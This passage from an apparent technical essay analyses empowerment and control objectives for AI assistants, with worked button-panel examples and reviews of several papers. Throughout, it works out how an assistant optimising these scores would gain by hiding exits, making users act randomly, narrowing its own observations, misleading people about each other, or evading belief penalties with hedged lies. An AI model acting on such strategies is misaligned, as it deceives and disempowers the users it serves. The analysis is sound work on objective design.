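Myers and colleagues also prove that exercised control sets a lower limit on how well people do on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, that every state is reachable, that the score extends far enough into the future, and that people tend to choose actions that actually serve their goals. The person at the scrambled panel violates the last assumption because they reliably choose the wrong button. None of the experiments used real people, whose false beliefs might matter in the same way.

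*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the score from text interactions, which suggests that a designer could also estimate it for people who work through a chat window. But the paper measures the AI agent's own influence, and its argument that more influence means more reward again relies on the assumption that all rewards are equally likely.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one simulated person's exercised control in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These rates count any average loss compared with a reference assistant, however small, and the researchers designed the worlds to bring out such conflicts. The results still show that the score can reward taking control from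 others. The researchers give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager.

### A coding assistant that writes the obvious parts

Ellis and colleagues adapted exercised control to code completion in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Let X be what a programmer types next and S⁺ the later state of the document. Given the code so far,

I(X; S⁺) = H(X) − H(X | S⁺) ≤ H(X).

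H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures in bits how unpredictable X is. H(X | S⁺) is the unpredictability that remains for someone who has seen the later document. If a language model can easily predict the next few words of code, H(X) is low and typing them gives the programmer little influence. The assistant should therefore write the predictable stretch and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

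Ellis and colleagues trained small open models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. For each piece of unfinished code, they used a language model that couldn't see the problem to estimate how much of the continuation was predictable, and they trained their models to suggest only that part. The solutions came from another language model, so the training used no feedback from people.

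The first test used 554 competitive programming problems and simulated programmers, who could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions before adding their own code. With one pairing of assistant and programmer, the success rate was 28.2%, compared with 9.7% for an assistant trained to suggest the next 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is an improvement of about 190%, but over a weak baseline, since the same assistant without extra training reached 17.0%. Across six pairings, the improvement over the best alternative ranged from about 10% to 150%, and the smallest gain was within the margin of error.

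Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
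| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

By these figures, people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant wrote less and interrupted less, which fits the aim of leaving decisions to the programmer. The study did not measure how much control people had over the finished program. Participants might also have preferred any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions.

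The entropy bound also loses the main advantage of exercised control. If someone presses four dummy buttons equally often, the entropy of the presses is 2 bits, although their mutual information with the lamps is 0. In a text editor this gap is small, because the later document normally contains what the programmer typed, but the score then mostly measures how unpredictable the typing is. A variable name that is hard to guess can therefore score higher than a predictable but important security check, even though the name makes no difference to what the program does.

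These experiments can't show whether an assistant would mislead people to raise its score. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set of texts, so it had no chance to make a programmer less predictable. An assistant like Myers and colleagues', which learns through live interaction, does have that chance.

### Random presses that count as control

Suppose the person at the hidden panel wants lamp 1 half the time and lamp 2 the other half. They press button 1 for lamp 1 and button 2 for lamp 2, and always succeed. They also believe that buttons 3 and 4 light lamp 2, so if the assistant asks them to spread the wear over buttons 2, 3 and 4, they see no reason to refuse. They now press button 1 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Exercised control rises from 1 bit to

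½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 6 = 1.79 bits.

The person has learned nothing, and their success rate has fallen from 100% to 67% because two out of three attempts to light lamp 2 now light lamp 3 or 4. If they found out, they would go back to button 2 and the score would return to 1 bit. The assistant therefore scores higher if it hides the lamps from them, as long as its own sensors still detect which lamp lights.

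Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula that splits this score into two parts. The first is the information the outcome gives about the person's goal. Here that is 1 bit, because lamp 1 means they wanted lamp 1 and any other lamp means they wanted lamp 2. The remaining 0.79 bits are "goal-blind influence", which comes from variation in the person's actions that their goal doesn't explain. Someone who always acts the same way for a given goal has no goal-blind influence. An assistant that maximises exercised control therefore has an incentive to make people act more randomly, even though people who know how to get what they want usually act less randomly. A designer could reward only the first part, but would need to know what the person wanted at each press, and the scrambled panel would still get the maximum score.

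Varied behavior can also score highly when the outcomes hardly differ. Ji and colleagues prove that an environment can offer any number of distinguishable behaviors whose results are all arbitrarily close together. For example, a heating dial could have 1,024 settings that all keep the room within a hundredth of a degree of 20°C. If a sensor can tell the settings apart, someone who turns the dial at random has 10 bits of exercised control but no influence over their comfort. Actual control has the same fault, because the dial's capacity is also 10 bits, but exercised control also gives the assistant a reason to get people to turn the dial.

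### Predictable people and what the assistant observes

Exercised control also depends on what the assistant knows about the situation. Suppose a sign above the working panel shows which lamp the person needs, all lamps are equally likely, and the person always presses the right button. If the assistant's record of the situation includes the sign, it can predict the press with certainty, so seeing the lamp adds no information and the score is 0 bits. If the assistant turns its camera away from the sign, the presses look random and the score rises to 2 bits.

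The person's beliefs, actions and results are the same in both cases, so the assistant scores higher only because it knows less. Myers and colleagues warn that their method could lead to this kind of reward hacking if an assistant can restrict the information in its observations. A designer could fix the cameras in place, but a person would still score lower on control the better the assistant could predict them.

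### Scrambled keys and noisy users

Exercised control is 2 bits on both the working and the scrambled panel. The remedy that Reddy and colleagues propose for scrambled keyboards, which assumes that confusing interfaces make people's commands noisier, adds a term for how closely commands follow the current state. If X is the command, S the current state and S′ the next one, the whole score is

I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S) = H(X) − H(X | S, S′).

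The first term on the left equals H(X) − H(X | S). H(X | S) measures how unpredictable the command is to someone who knows the state, so confused users should raise it and lower the score. Reddy and colleagues include H(X) because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating users so much that they always gave the same command.

Even if the assumption about noisy users is right, the penalty can disappear from the total. The second term on the left equals H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′), so H(X | S) cancels when the two terms are added. Noise therefore lowers the total only to the extent that it can't be inferred from the next state. On the scrambled panel every press lights a different lamp, so all the noise can be inferred and none of it lowers the total.

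The table applies the score to people who follow the sign. The state includes the sign, and a confused person presses a random button half the time.

| Panel and person | I(S; X) | I(X; S′ given S) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, confident | 2.00 bits | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Scrambled, confident | 2.00 bits | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Scrambled, confused | 0.45 bits | 1.55 bits | 2.00 bits |
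| Dummy, confident | 2.00 bits | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |

The last row shows a new problem. A person who follows the sign at a dummy panel gets the full score, because the added term rewards commands that follow the situation, even if the commands have no effect. An assistant that controlled the sign could earn 2 bits by telling people which useless button to press. Reddy and colleagues' interfaces only translate commands, so they have no sign to control, but an assistant that talks can give people instructions in the same way a sign does.

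The remedy nevertheless worked in a test where 12 people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose directions the software had rotated by an unknown angle. The software tried up to 30 angles per person in search of the one with the highest score. Within 30 minutes, people were reaching the targets faster than with random angles, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how close they kept the cursor to the target. Awkward angles may have scored badly despite the cancellation partly because confused users sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where some commands have no effect.

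The search usually settled on either a normal mouse or one rotated by 180 degrees. A rotated mouse is a scrambled interface, but people find it easy to understand and compensate for. The score does not penalize scrambling. This does little harm when people can see the result at once and adjust, as they can with a cursor, but it is more dangerous when they find out late or never.

Reddy and colleagues also found that the score can depend heavily on how far ahead influence is measured. In recordings of the video game Lunar Lander, one software copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. When the researchers measured the player's influence over the next moment, better landings had lower scores. When they measured influence over the end of the game, better landings had higher scores, because a player who hasn't crashed can still affect where the craft lands. To choose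 between these horizons, a designer has to know when people want their commands to take effect.

### The one-way door

In the room with four buttons and a concealed door to an empty cell, a person who uses the buttons equally produces 2 bits in each of two periods, for a total of 4.00 bits. If the assistant discloses the door at the start, the person takes it half the time and otherwise presses a random button. The first period still yields

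½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 8 = 2 bits.

There is a 50% chance that they are still in the room for the second period, so that period yields 1 bit on average. The total is 3.00 bits, which means the assistant scores higher by concealing the door.

Exercised control removes the double credit that actual control gives for a hidden door. Concealing the door and walling it up both score 4.00 bits, since the person uses the same four buttons either way. But the assistant still has an incentive to keep the person in the room. Over two periods, concealment beats disclosure if an informed person would take the door more than about 26% of the time in each period, close to the 28% for perceived control. Over ten periods, the threshold falls to about 0.13%, compared with 3.4% for perceived control. It is this low because a rarely used exit adds very little variation, while each departure ends all later variation.

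Myers and colleagues consider this bias against commitments perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. They give the example of a family that has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child.

The assistant can score higher than it would by concealing the door if it also controls how attractive the door sounds. Over two periods, it scores highest by mentioning the door but making it sound so unappealing that the person takes it only about 10% of the time. This raises the total to 4.31 bits, because the occasional departure adds more variation in the first period than it removes in the second. A person who would leave half the time after hearing an accurate description now mostly stays.

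## Scoring whether the human can reach their goals

The scrambled panel scores as well as the working one on actual, perceived and exercised control, because mutual information doesn't measure whether people get the lamp they wanted. A designer can avoid this by listing things a person might want and asking how likely the person would be to get each one if they tried. Heitzig and Potham built a measure of human power on this idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026).

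### From possible goals to bits

In this approach, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which lamp 3 is lit. Let C(g) be the probability that the person reaches goal g if they pursue it, acting as they really would. (The full definition also discounts goals that take longer to reach, which makes no difference for a single button press.) The person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

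where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

The assistant needs a model of what the person would do for each possible goal, but it doesn't estimate which goal they have. The model can include habits, mistakes and false beliefs. The table adds goal attainment to the earlier scores for the four panels, with lighting each lamp as a possible goal. The last column shows the score if the assistant wrongly assumes that everyone knows the wiring.

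| Panel | Actual control | Perceived control | Exercised control | Goal attainment | Goal attainment if the assistant assumes an informed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dummy | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hidden | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Scrambled | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | minus infinity | 2 bits |

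At the dummy panel, the person can reach only one goal, lamp 1. At the hidden panel, they can reach lamps 1 and 2, but someone who wants lamp 3 never tries button 3 because they think no button lights it. At the scrambled panel, every first press lights the wrong lamp, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

The last column is the same as actual control. Goal attainment therefore improves on capacity at these panels only if the assistant's model of the person includes the person's mistakes. With an accurate model, the score rewards honest help. In the earlier example with a broken panel, repairing it and announcing the repair scores highest, as it does under exercised control.

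The score also removes the incentive to make people press buttons at random. At the hidden panel, exercised control rose from 1 bit to 1.79 bits when the assistant persuaded the person to spread their presses over buttons 2, 3 and 4. If lamps 1 and 2 are the possible goals and ζ = 2, the same persuasion lowers goal attainment from 1 bit to log₂(1 + 1/9), or 0.15 bits, because the person then gets lamp 2 only a third of the time.

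*A Fair Objective* avoids infinite scores by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. For example, if leaving all the lamps dark counts as a goal, the person has already reached it, and each sum rises by 1. The four panels then score 2.32, 1, 1.58 and 0 bits.

### The preference for reliable outcomes

The exponent ζ determines how much the score favours certainty. In the earlier example, both rooms have a capacity of 1 bit. Each of Room A's two actions always has the same result, while each of Room B's two actions leads at random to one of two cells. With ζ = 2, goal attainment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit in Room A and log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits in Room B.

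*A Fair Objective* adopts this preference as an axiom, although many participants in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment preferred having more possibilities.

The preference can also reward changes that give people no influence. A panel that lights a random lamp whichever button someone presses scores log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. An assistant could raise this to 0 by rewiring the panel so that it always lights lamp 1. *A Fair Objective* treats the negative score as a sign that chance, not the person, controls the outcome. It suggests ζ = 2 partly because total control over a given number of outcomes then scores as far above zero as pure chance over the same number scores below it.

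### Expected and effective attainment

Heitzig and Potham calculate attainment, the chance that a person reaches a goal, in two ways. The first is the chance the person expects, which the robot uses to predict what they will do. The second is their effective chance, given how everyone will really behave, and only this one counts towards their power. In this version, a person's false beliefs are about what other people and the robot will do. The 2026 version allows any model of how a person acts for each goal, so it can also represent someone who is wrong about the wiring.

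The separation breaks down when Heitzig and Potham extend their formula to people who can't see the whole state of the world. The extended formula averages effective attainment over the states the person considers possible, given what they have observed. If someone is 90% sure that a dead panel works perfectly, the formula gives them a 0.9 chance of lighting each lamp, or log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 bits of power, even though no button does anything. This brings back the main fault of perceived control. People who reason perfectly from accurate starting beliefs would be right on average, but an assistant could still gain by misleading anyone else.

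Heitzig and Potham tested the version without hidden information in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a useful proof of concept for physical help, but the robot couldn't tell the person anything, true or false.

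### Why attainment guarantees information but not the reverse

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected goal attainment to the information-based scores in November 2026. They imagine an observer who watches what happens and tries to work out which of N equally likely goals the person was pursuing. Let G be the goal, A the person's actions and ξ (xi) the resulting sequence of states. Then

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ capacity.

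B is a minimum calculated from the person's power. The next term, which the paper calls goal revelation, is the information the outcome gives about the goal. I(A → ξ) is a version of exercised control for people who react to events as they happen. Capacity is actual control, calculated here over the whole sequence of states.

Each inequality has a fairly simple reason:

- If people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually identify the goal by seeing which one they reached.
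- A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than passes through those actions.
- Capacity is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

The formula for the minimum is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^power / N.

Here e is an upper limit on how often the observer guesses wrong, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). B is zero if e is at least (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing. The formula assumes that no outcome satisfies two goals and that the person keeps the same goal throughout.

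At the working panel, e is 0 and all four quantities are 2 bits. At the hidden panel, the person can reach half the goals, so e is 1/2 and B is 0.21 bits. At the scrambled panel, B is 0 while the other three are 2 bits. High attainment therefore guarantees high scores further along the chain, but those scores can also be high when attainment is low.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each of the other scores. For capacity, they imagine a person who has three steps to enter one of four rooms. The assistant can either let the doors open or block them and activate a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. With the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and a capacity of 9 bits. With the doors, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which gives 13 histories and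 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity would therefore activate the board, and the person couldn't enter any room.

The choice would be the same under the original definition of empowerment, which counts only final states. The board can end up in 64 settings (6 bits), while the person can end up in five places (2.32 bits) if the doors open.

The earlier scrambled interface with two goals shows that no formula based on revelation alone could establish that people are getting what they want. Revelation is 0.9 bits with both the proper interface and the scrambled one, but scrambling reduces attainment from 0.9 to 0 and B from 0.53 bits to 0. Goal attainment detects scrambling without Reddy and colleagues' assumption that scrambling makes users' commands noisier.

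Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the scores ranked the same state first in their simulation of random tables, which had 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Capacity and revelation had the same top state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and B did in 41.8%. Revelation and goal attainment with ζ = 1 also matched in 41.8%, because in this simulation the state with the highest B also had the highest power.

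Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest B was at the 96th percentile for revelation. So the scores often lead to similar choices when nothing is scrambled and every outcome is something a person might want. Either of the faults in the counterexamples could make the choices very different, and the simulation excluded both.

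The bounds assume that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the state of the world. They still apply to someone who consistently presses the wrong button, because the proof holds however the person acts. They don't cover someone who relies on a screen that the assistant can fake.

### Commitments that help people plan

An assistant scored on whether people can reach their goals has a reason to tell them how it will behave. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and can press one of two buttons. The robot can promise to do A after button 1 and B after button 2. If the promise is binding and the person always presses the right button, they can reach either goal and have 1 bit of power. If the robot simply does A, they have 0 bits. If it keeps its plan for the buttons secret, they can only guess which one to press, so they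 have a 1/2 chance of reaching each goal and their power is log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit.

A false promise from the robot doesn't raise the score, because a person who believes it reaches neither goal when the robot does the opposite. So unlike C(V), the score rewards the robot for being honest about its own behaviour, provided that people act on what it tells them.

*A Fair Objective* proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person and a robot that can bind itself to any plan. Committing to the plan it would have followed anyway never lowers the robot's score and usually raises it. Real plans are often too complicated to explain in full, so the paper suggests that a robot with only a few buttons could group similar goals and label each button with a plan that suits one group. Someone with an unusual goal might then find no suitable button.

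The incentive to commit also depends on how competent the robot thinks the person is. If the person presses the right button with probability q, a commitment gives them log₂(2q²) bits, which is more than the 0 bits from doing A only if q is above about 71%. A robot that wrongly estimates q to be below that threshold will therefore make the decision for them.

A less drastic response to mistakes is for the robot to ask for confirmation. In an example from *A Fair Objective*, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. Obeying the first command gives a discounted success rate of 89%. Asking once for confirmation, and starting again if the answers differ, raises it to 96%. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, so the robot asks only once.

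### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximises capacity would offer as many distinguishable options as possible. An assistant scored on whether the human can reach their goals would offer fewer, because people make more mistakes when they have more options.

Suppose the menu has k options, each of which achieves a different goal. A common model of imperfect choice gives the intended option a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1, where β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses. They pick the right option with probability

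q = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Their power is log₂(k q^ζ), or

log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and checking whole numbers shows that six options score slightly better than seven.

| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing the intended one | Capacity | Goal attainment |
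|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 2.00 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 3.58 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 50 | 13% | 5.64 bits | −0.22 bits |

*A Fair Objective* presents this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the best menu is still long enough that the person gets the wrong thing 40% of the time. With ζ = 2, a more reliable chooser does no better, because the assistant keeps adding options until the success rate is only a little over half. At β = 5, it would offer about 147 options. A larger ζ would shorten the menu and make success more likely.

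The formula determines how many options to show but not which ones. All goals count equally, so the assistant loses no points if the option it leaves out is the one a particular person wants. It also has no reason to mention that the menu is incomplete. If the score includes later periods, the assistant can choose which options to show based on where they lead. In the room with one door to a richer room and another to an empty cell, it would again score higher by mentioning only the richer room than by mentioning both.

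### False expectations about other people

When people's success depends on one another, the assistant can help them reach their goals more often by misleading them about what others will do. Some of these lies become true because people believe them. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a hare or a stag. Suppose a hare hunt succeeds 60% of the time, while a stag hunt succeeds 90% of the time if both take part and never if only one does. Each hunter expects the other to hunt a hare, so both hunt hares.

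The assistant now tells each hunter privately that the other has already decided to hunt the stag. Neither has, but both join in, and each then sees the other doing what the assistant said. If catching food is the only goal and ζ = 2, each hunter's power rises from log₂ 0.36 = −1.47 bits to log₂ 0.81 = −0.30 bits. An honest proposal to hunt the stag together could have the same result, since each hunter does better by joining if they expect the other to join. The lie and the proposal score the same, so the assistant would choose whichever took less effort or was more likely to work.

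In other cases the lie has to stay false to work. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect, with these chances of success:

| One person's choice | If the other defects | If the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1/6 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 1/3 | 3/4 |

If the robot convinces each person that the other will defect, each does better by cooperating. Both then cooperate, which makes their beliefs about each other false, and each succeeds 75% of the time instead of the 33% they expected. If each knew the other would cooperate, both would defect and their chances would fall to about 17%.

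When both people have correct beliefs and each makes a fixed choice, one defects and always succeeds, while the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time. The objective combines people's power, giving extra weight to whoever has the least. With ζ = 2 and the inequality parameter set to 1, the combined score is −3.32 bits for this honest outcome and −1.83 bits for the lie.

An honest mediator could get most of that gain. It could announce that a quarter of the time it advises both people to cooperate, and otherwise it advises one of them, chosen at random, to defect and the other to cooperate. Each person hears only their own advice. Someone advised to cooperate knows there is a 40% chance that the other person received the same advice. That gives them a 50% chance of success whether they cooperate or defect, so they have no reason to disobey. Someone advised to defect knows that the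 other person was told to cooperate, and does best by defecting. Each person succeeds about 69% of the time, and the combined score is −2.08 bits. The lie scores higher, so the objective would reward it if it went undetected.

This game is played only once. If the same people played again, each would have seen the other cooperate and might defect. An assistant would gain by hiding what the other person had done or inventing an explanation for it. Heitzig and Potham say the better result might justify the manipulation, but they also suggest a penalty for false beliefs about others' behaviour.

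### The one-way door

Suppose the possible goals in the room with four buttons and a concealed door to an empty cell are lighting each of the four lamps and being in the cell. Someone in the room can reach five goals (2.32 bits) if they know about the door and four (2 bits) if they don't. Over two periods, the total is 4.00 bits if the assistant conceals the door, and 3.48 bits if it discloses the door at the start and the person leaves half the time. These totals are the same as for perceived control. As before, concealment scores higher if an informed person would leave more than 28% of the time.

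The assistant can score even higher by telling the person about the door and talking them out of using it. Attainment measures whether they could reach the cell if they wanted to, so they keep all 2.32 bits in both periods, for a total of 4.64 bits, even if the assistant's description ensures that they never want to. Under exercised control, an exit that nobody ever used would add nothing to the score.

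Heitzig and Potham's robot treats all possible goals as equally likely, so with five goals it would expect the person to leave a fifth of the time, when they actually leave half the time. Disclosure would then total 4.18 bits, and the robot would mention the door.

Instead of adding up power, the full objective in *A Fair Objective* can give one person's periods a penalty of 2^(−power) each and minimize the expected total. It does this when its parameters for aversion to inequality and risk are 1 and later periods count as much as the first. The penalty is then 1/4 for a period with four reachable goals, 1/5 for one with five and 1 for one in the cell. Over two periods, concealment has a total penalty of 0.50. Disclosure has an expected penalty of 0.56 if the person leaves a fifth of the time, so the robot would hide the door after all. Compared with adding up power, the chance of leaving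 above which the robot hides the door falls from 28% to 12.5% over two periods, and from 3.4% to about 1.4% over ten. An aversion to risk that seems sensible in a safety-minded design therefore makes the robot hide exits in more cases.

Heitzig and Potham consider a more extreme case, in which a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person starts with power equivalent to 100 reachable goals, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before. The robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it in any given step is below about one in a million. The threshold is this low because the pill adds only one option to about a hundred others, while the coma would remove almost all of them. Few people would object to caution about such a pill, but the same calculation would apply to any permanent departure after which the assistant counts only one goal as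 reachable, such as deleting an account.

### Convenient models and convenient goals

Scoring goal attainment requires a model of how people act and a list of what they might want, neither of which is needed to measure capacity. *A Fair Objective* warns that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate versions of both, leading to "wishful thinking". It considers the model of human behaviour a particular danger and calls for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

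At the hidden panel, for example, if the assistant comes to assume that the person knows the wiring, the score rises from 1 bit to 2 without any teaching. The assistant then has no reason to explain buttons 3 and 4, because it models the person as already understanding them. At the scrambled panel, the same assumption raises the score from the worst possible to the best. Unlike a lie to the user, this error doesn't change what the person believes, so interviewing people about their beliefs would reveal it only if someone compared their answers with the assistant's model.

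The list of goals can be just as misleading. *A Fair Objective* notes that some goals may appear in many more variations than others. Suppose someone at the dummy panel can light lamp 1 at any of eight moments. If the list counts each moment as a separate goal, the dummy panel scores 3 bits. The working panel scores 2 bits if its list has only one goal for each lamp, so an assistant that could choose the lists would have no reason to repair the dummy panel.

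To avoid this kind of manipulation, *A Fair Objective* considers counting every possible state of the world as a goal, or every possible continuation of events where states can recur. Nobody would then have to choose a list of goals. But this would bring back the problem with the board of switches. If a person knows how everything responds and delay is hardly penalized, the board offers 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 reachable continuations over three steps, or 9.2 bits. The open doors offer at most 28, or 4.8 bits, so the assistant would again activate the useless board and block the rooms.

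Choosing goals that matter to people would prevent this, but someone has to decide which goals those are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that maximises attainment can exploit this choice, and they don't claim that any score they compare is a safe objective on its own.

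## Repairs that tie the human's beliefs to the truth

An objective based on perceived control rewards an assistant for creating illusions, and one based on actual control gives it no reason to correct them. A designer could try to score both by counting control only if the person has it and believes they have it.

### The smaller of actual and perceived control

The simplest way to tie the person's beliefs to the truth is to score min(C(W), C(V)), the smaller of the two capacities. The dummy panel then scores 0 bits, despite the person's 2 bits of perceived control. The hidden panel scores 1 bit, or 2 if the assistant explains the overlooked buttons. In the earlier example of a broken panel, where a repair subtracts 0.5 and a message 0.1, repairing the panel and telling the person scores 1.4, a silent repair −0.5 and a false announcement −0.1. The assistant also gains nothing by exaggerating.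 If a panel works 80% of the time, actual control limits the score to 1.6 bits, however reliable the person thinks it is.

The scrambled panel still scores 2 bits, the same as the working one, so a careless repair scores as high as a careful one. Four buttons can be connected to four lamps in 24 ways if each button lights a different lamp. All 24 score 2 bits, although only one matches what the person expects and nine get every button wrong.

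A designer could avoid this by counting only the buttons whose effects the person predicts correctly. That leaves four buttons on the working panel (2 bits), two on the hidden panel (1 bit), one on the dummy panel (0 bits) and none on the scrambled panel. These results are close to those from goal attainment.

Both versions still reward hiding the one-way door. They give the same totals as perceived control, 4.00 bits for concealment and 3.48 for disclosure.

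### Penalising false beliefs

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a penalty for the "Shannon divergence" between what people believe about one another's behaviour and the robot's own model of that behaviour. This is meant to discourage the robot from lying about what others will do and encourage it to share what it knows. The paper gives no formula for the penalty. A similar penalty could cover beliefs about buttons.

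The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a natural choice. For each button, let W be the true probabilities of the lamps, V the probabilities the person believes, and M the average of the two. Then

JS = ½ Σ W log₂(W/M) + ½ Σ V log₂(V/M),

where the sums run over the lamps. JS is 0 if the person is exactly right and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if every lamp they expect is one that never lights. The score becomes

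C(W) − λ × (average JS over the buttons),

where the designer chooses the weight λ. The table uses λ = 3.

| Panel | Buttons the person is wrong about | Smaller of actual and perceived control | Actual control minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 of 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dummy | 3 of 4 | 0 bits | −2.25 bits |
| Hidden | 2 of 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Scrambled | 4 of 4 | 2 bits | −1 bit |

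The penalty distinguishes the scrambled panel from the working one, but it can never exceed its weight λ, while capacity keeps growing with the number of buttons. A scrambled panel with n buttons scores log₂ n − λ bits, and a working panel with two buttons scores 1 bit, so the scrambled panel scores higher once n exceeds 2^(λ+1). For λ = 3, this threshold is 16 buttons, and a scrambled panel with 32 buttons scores 2 bits even though its user never gets the lamp they want. Raising λ to 10 moves the threshold to 2,048 buttons, but every fixed λ has such a threshold.

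The threshold is easier to reach than it looks because capacity also grows with the number of presses. Suppose the designer scores sequences of T presses that the person makes before seeing any lamps. The scrambled four-button panel then scores 2T − λ bits, and the honest two-button panel scores T bits. With λ = 3, four presses are enough for the scrambled panel to score higher, with 5 bits to the honest panel's 4.

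An assistant can also lower the average penalty by adding buttons that the person understands. If it adds 12 buttons to the scrambled panel and truthfully labels them as doing nothing, the person is wrong about only 4 buttons in 16, and the penalty falls from 3 bits to 0.75. Actual control rises to 2.32 bits because "no lamp" is now a fifth outcome, so the score goes from −1 to 1.57 bits. Adding up the divergences instead of averaging them prevents this. It also stops large scrambled panels from scoring highest, since each misunderstood button adds 3 bits to the penalty and at most 1 bit to capacity.

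Another option is a divergence with no upper limit, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ W log₂(W/V), which is infinite if something happens that the person thought impossible. Every panel except the working one then scores minus infinity, so overlooking two buttons is penalized as much as being wrong about all four.

A hedged lie can still score well despite the penalty. Suppose each button always lights one lamp, but the assistant says it lights that lamp only 49% of the time and the expected lamp the other 51%. The person still presses the wrong button every time, but the divergence is only log₂(1/0.49), or 1.03 bits per button. With λ = 3, a scrambled panel with 18 buttons then scores 1.08 bits and beats the honest two-button panel. Swapping V and W in the formula would make the penalty for this lie infinite, but it would do the same whenever a person had the slightest doubt about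 a button that never fails.

### Requiring accurate beliefs

A designer could forbid the assistant from leaving people with false beliefs, rather than penalising it for them, and have it maximise people's actual control within that rule. Giving people more options then couldn't make up for leaving them mistaken about what those options do.

But an assistant can satisfy a rule or avoid a penalty by changing the world to fit the person's beliefs. At the dummy panel, that means repairing the wiring. At the hidden panel, it can mean rewiring buttons 3 and 4 to light lamp 2, as the person already thinks they do. With the averaged penalty and λ = 3, this raises the score from 0.5 bits to 1. Explaining the buttons would raise it to 2, so the assistant removes options by rewiring only if the effort of explaining lowers the score by over 1 bit more than the effort of rewiring does. Options that are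 hard to explain, such as an unusual legal right or a complicated medical treatment, are most at risk.

The one-way door creates the same temptation. Suppose the designer treats the hidden door as a fifth action that the person wrongly expects to do nothing. The totals over two periods are then:

| What the assistant does | Smaller of actual and perceived control | Actual control minus penalty, λ = 3 | Actual control with an accuracy rule |
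|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the door | 4.00 bits | 3.44 bits | Forbidden |
| Mentions it only in period 2 | 4.32 bits | 4.04 bits | Forbidden |
| Walls it up | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Discloses it at the start | 3.48 bits | 3.48 bits | 3.48 bits |

With the penalty, permanent concealment now scores below disclosure, but waiting until the last period and walling up the door both score higher than disclosure. The accuracy rule excludes waiting, so the assistant walls up the door, and the person then correctly believes that the room has no exit.

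A second rule could forbid the assistant to reduce actual control, which would rule out the wall and permit only disclosure. *A Fair Objective* considers such a rule for its own power score and warns that it might be impossible to satisfy. Here that would happen if the person could not understand an option that the assistant was not allowed to remove. A strict accuracy rule would also forbid useful simplifications, such as a driver's belief that the accelerator simply makes the car go faster.

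### Holding beliefs at a baseline

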